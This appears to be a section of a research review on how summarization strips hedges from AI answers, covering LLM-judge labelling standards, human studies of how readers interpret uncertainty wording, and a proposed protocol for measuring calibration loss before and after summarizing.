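After splitting or extraction, a grader decides whether the answer is right, and it may count an explanation against the answer. *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (Valjakka, Mylläri et al., 2026) distinguishes two standards. Under reference faithfulness, an answer is hallucinated if it contains anything the short reference answer doesn't support. Under factual correctness, it is hallucinated only if it contradicts the reference or contains a false specific claim. A correct answer that adds a true detail fails the first standard but passes the second.

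Valjakka and colleagues had a person label 900 answers for factual correctness, then compared seven LLM judges with those labels. A second person labelled 300 of the answers and agreed closely with the first (kappa = 0.81). GPT-5.4 marked 381 of the 499 correct answers as hallucinated when given a faithfulness prompt, and 76 when given a correctness prompt. Claude Opus 4.7 marked 84 with the faithfulness prompt and 54 with the correctness prompt, so two strong models can apply the same ambiguous instruction quite differently. In a separate test with GPT-5-mini, changing the standard made a difference, but making the prompt more detailed did not.

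When the elaboration was removed from answers and they were graded again with the faithfulness prompt, the share of correct answers marked as hallucinated fell from 52.9% to 23.2%.

This test covered elaboration in general, not hedges. But a caveat with a reason, such as "the harbour office has not confirmed this", adds information that is missing from a reference answer of "Monday", so a strict grader might well count it as a fault. A developer who chose between models with such a grader would then tend to favour those that omit caveats. Valjakka and colleagues don't object to the faithfulness standard for summaries, where support from the source is often the right check.

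### Calibration as the reader experiences it

Band and colleagues approach the problem from the other end. They start with a person who asks a model for a paragraph on some topic and later faces a question the paragraph bears on. A doctor might read a generated clinical note and then have to decide what the patient has. If x is the question and z is the text, the reader's forecast is f(x, z), which gives a probability to each possible answer. The model is calibrated for that reader if

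P(top answer is correct | its forecast probability = β) = β

for every β. This is the ordinary definition of calibration, applied to the reader's forecasts instead of the model's own numbers.

They used the idea to train Llama 2 7B, a small open model. They first sampled many paragraphs on the same topic and had another model merge them into one that stated confidence in each claim based on how often it appeared. If 90% of the paragraphs named one band and 5% named another, the merged text would report both, with much more confidence in the first. The summarizer therefore adds doubt that no single paragraph expressed, based on where the paragraphs disagree. After training on these merged texts, the model wrote new paragraphs and received a reward equal to the logarithm of the probability that a simulated reader gave to the right answer.

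Readers of the trained model were better calibrated than readers of models trained only for factual accuracy, and at least as accurate. Results were similar for human and simulated readers. For the final evaluation, Band and colleagues used calibration error instead of the logarithmic score, which becomes infinite when a reader gives the right answer a probability of zero. Stripped hedges would cause the same problem by encouraging readers to rule answers out completely, whereas the Brier score would stay finite.

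Reader-based calibration works well when caveats may be stripped, because f depends only on the text the reader gets. An evaluator can replace the original with the summary and ask the same questions.

It can also detect lost claims, because an evaluator can ask readers about a claim that the text no longer contains. Suppose readers in the invented example know nothing about the 20 deleted claims and give each a 50% chance. The Brier score over all 100 questions is then 0.121, compared with 0.113 for the original and 0.125 for random stripping. By this measure, deleting a doubtful claim is slightly less harmful than stating it flatly, but still worse than keeping it with its caveat.

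The order would change with other numbers. If only half the deleted claims had been true, a hedge that readers took as 70% would have been misleading, and deletion would have helped. The result also depends on the evaluator's questions, which have to come from the original text because questions drawn from the summary would miss the deleted claims.

### How people read hedges and short answers

Steyvers and colleagues had 301 people read explanations from three models, including GPT-3.5, and estimate the chance that each answer was right. The models' internal confidence separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of about 0.75 to 0.78, compared with 0.59 to 0.60 for the estimates of people who read the models' ordinary explanations.

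Readers trusted answers marked "I am not sure" least, "I am somewhat sure" more, and "I am sure" most. They also trusted long explanations more than short ones, and short ones more than an answer with only a hedge. The median length of the long explanations was 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, compared with about nine words for the answers with only a hedge. The extra words didn't help readers tell correct answers from incorrect ones. The average AUROC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with only a hedge.

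Summarizing can therefore raise trust by deleting a hedge or lower it by deleting the explanation. A program that rates the certainty of each sentence would detect only the deleted hedge.

Steyvers and colleagues estimated the effect of matching hedges to the model's internal confidence by keeping only the ratings in which the wording happened to match. In these ratings, readers' estimates were better calibrated and better at separating right answers from wrong ones. Readers' own answers to the questions were no more accurate, perhaps because they knew too little to replace an answer they had reason to doubt.

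Hedges help most when they are on incorrect claims. In *Referential Uncertainty in Human--AI Collaboration* (2026), people worked with an AI system over a series of turns. When researchers hedged exactly the turns where the system was wrong, acceptance of those turns fell from 59% to 34%, while acceptance of correct turns barely changed. When the system chose which turns to hedge, 69% of its hedges were on errors. Acceptance of those errors fell from 57% to 41%, but acceptance of the correct turns it had hedged fell from 87% to 49%.

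Readers' acceptance of unhedged errors rose slightly, from 56% to 62%. The differences with self-chosen hedges could be due to chance. But if this increase is real, readers who have seen hedges elsewhere take the absence of one as reassurance. A summary that kept half its hedges might then mislead people about the claims that lost theirs more than a summary with no hedges would.

Do and Geyer (2025), in *Hide or Highlight*, tested deletion directly. They showed 148 fellow IBM employees short biographies written by ChatGPT, in which an average of 43% of the individual facts were wrong. Some people saw the text unchanged, some saw the doubtful parts highlighted, some saw the reliable parts highlighted, and others saw a version with the doubtful parts removed or made vague. Participants then judged whether a statement about the subject of the biography was correct.

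| Version | Appropriate judgements | Trust (1–5) | Completeness (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 78% | 3.22 | 3.45 |
| Doubtful parts highlighted | 66% | 3.23 | 3.39 |
| Reliable parts highlighted | 78% | 3.31 | 3.61 |
| Doubtful parts removed | 86% | 3.87 | 3.07 |
| Doubtful parts made vague | 90% | 3.87 | 3.43 |

People made better judgments when the doubtful parts were removed or vague than when they were highlighted. The differences in perceived completeness were too small to distinguish from chance, even though one version replaced the removed text with "[..]".

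This supports deleting doubtful claims instead of marking them, but the conditions were unusually favourable to deletion. Do and Geyer used human labels to decide what to remove, so they removed false claims and kept true ones. A summarizer that cuts for length has no such labels and rarely shows where it has removed something.

### The same hedge, read differently

People interpret the same hedge differently, which worsens the Brier score even when their average interpretation is correct. In the earlier example, claims marked "probably" were true 70% of the time, and the score was 0.21 because every reader took the word to mean 70%. If half the readers take it to mean 50% and half 90%, the average is still 70%, but each reader is off by 20 points and the expected score rises to 0.25. The increase of 0.04 equals the variance of the readers' interpretations.

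For this reason, Yeh and colleagues represent a hedge as a distribution of probabilities instead of a single number. They use a beta distribution with parameters α and β, where α/(α + β) gives the average reading and α + β shows how closely readers agree. Their error measure penalizes a misleading phrase more heavily when readers agree on its meaning. A wrong answer that sounded confident to every reader scored 2.93, while one that sounded fairly confident but divided readers scored 0.49. The readers were the three small language models, so the spread among people may be different.

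People's readings of uncertainty markers also vary by language. In *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025) showed bilingual people the opening words of an AI system's answers to hard geography questions, such as "I think it's", and asked whether they would rely on the answer or look it up. The same people were more likely to rely on the answer when the wording was in Japanese than when it was in English, whether it was a hedge or a booster. A faithful translation can therefore keep a hedge but weaken its effect.

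Rathi and colleagues calculate overreliance risk by multiplying how often people rely on boosters, such as "I'm sure", by how often answers with boosters are wrong. For GPT-4o, the risk is 7.5% in English and 11.7% in Japanese. They also note that people rely on plain statements even more than on boosters. If so, deleting "I think" may do more harm than replacing it with "I'm sure", although a certainty scale that puts boosters at the top would rank the replacement as worse.

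### Scoring the text or asking readers

Scoring the text is cheap and repeatable, and it shows which claim each change affects. Tao and colleagues trained a small model to convert a hedged sentence into a confidence score from 0 to 100. Its mean squared error against average human ratings was 51, or a typical miss of about 7 points. GPT-5 with a direct prompt had a mean squared error of 183, or about 14 points, and each batch cost money.

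But filtering had removed much of the disagreement from the human ratings behind that result. Tao and colleagues collected 50,000 ratings and kept only those within one standard deviation of the average that careful raters gave for each level of confidence. About a quarter remained, and only 1,622 of the 10,000 expressions still had the three ratings needed for the test set. Some of the discarded ratings were careless, such as a confidence of 100 for a refusal to answer. Others may have come from honest raters who interpret hedges differently. The model's accuracy therefore measures how well it predicts a consensus, and a real reader's interpretation may be far from that consensus.

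Measuring calibration by asking readers captures effects that scoring the text misses, including those of length, language and missing claims. It is slower, and the answers depend on what people already know and how much they trust AI in general. Band and colleagues reduced the influence of prior knowledge by telling readers to ignore it, which makes the text's effect clearer but the situation less natural.

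Simulated readers cost less and matched people well in that study. But they probably take in more of the text than people do, because a language model processes every word it is given, while a person may read the headline and skip the sentence with the caveat. A simulated reader should therefore get only the text a person would be likely to see.

The best way to combine the two methods is to score every claim with a program and have people read a sample. If the program's scores show little change in certainty but readers become much more confident, the program is missing something, such as a caveat that has moved to where readers overlook it.

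### A protocol for reporting

No study appears to have used all of the following steps together, but each has a precedent in the work described so far.

1. Collect the model's first answers and estimate its internal confidence in each claim by one method, stated in the results. If a length limit applies while the model is writing, repeat the estimate under that limit.
2. List the claims in the first answer with their hedges, sources and conditions attached, and have a person check a sample of the list.
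3. Produce the final text at several lengths, and in the form users will receive, whether that is a notification, a table cell or a spoken reply.
4. Match each claim to the final text and record whether it is missing, has lost its hedge, sounds more certain, sounds less certain or is unchanged. Record lost conditions separately.
5. Rate expressed certainty in both texts with the same scorer, and report calibration error and the Brier score before and after for the claims that survive.
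6. Report claim loss as a share of all claims, and hedge loss as a share of the hedged claims that survive. Give inflation and deflation as two figures, with the calibration error for the altered claims alone.
7. Show the first text to some people and the final text to others, and ask both groups the same questions, drawn from the first text.

Separate groups are necessary in the last step because anyone who has read the original will remember its caveats.

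Even when a system keeps confidence as a number until the final output, the words it then chooses can be miscalibrated. Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil (2026), in *Consistent but Miscalibrated*, gave nine language models the output of a simulated forecasting system and had them express the forecast's uncertainty, rather than their own, by choosing among seven phrases from "exceptionally unlikely" to "virtually certain". The models usually chose the same phrase for the same input, but their choices didn't reliably follow the order of the probabilities. They did worse when they had to describe how uncertain the forecast was. Supplying the exact summary figures didn't solve the problem. An evaluation that checked only the stored number would miss this error.

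The precision of such a study depends on how many claims lose their hedges. In the invented example, 14 of the 20 stripped claims were true. The margin of error on that 70% is about 20 points either way, nearly as large as the 25-point calibration error. With 200 stripped claims, it would be about 6 points. If a fifth of all claims have hedges and a summarizer strips one hedge in five, finding 200 stripped claims means checking about 5,000 claims, which is practical for a program but not for human readers alone.
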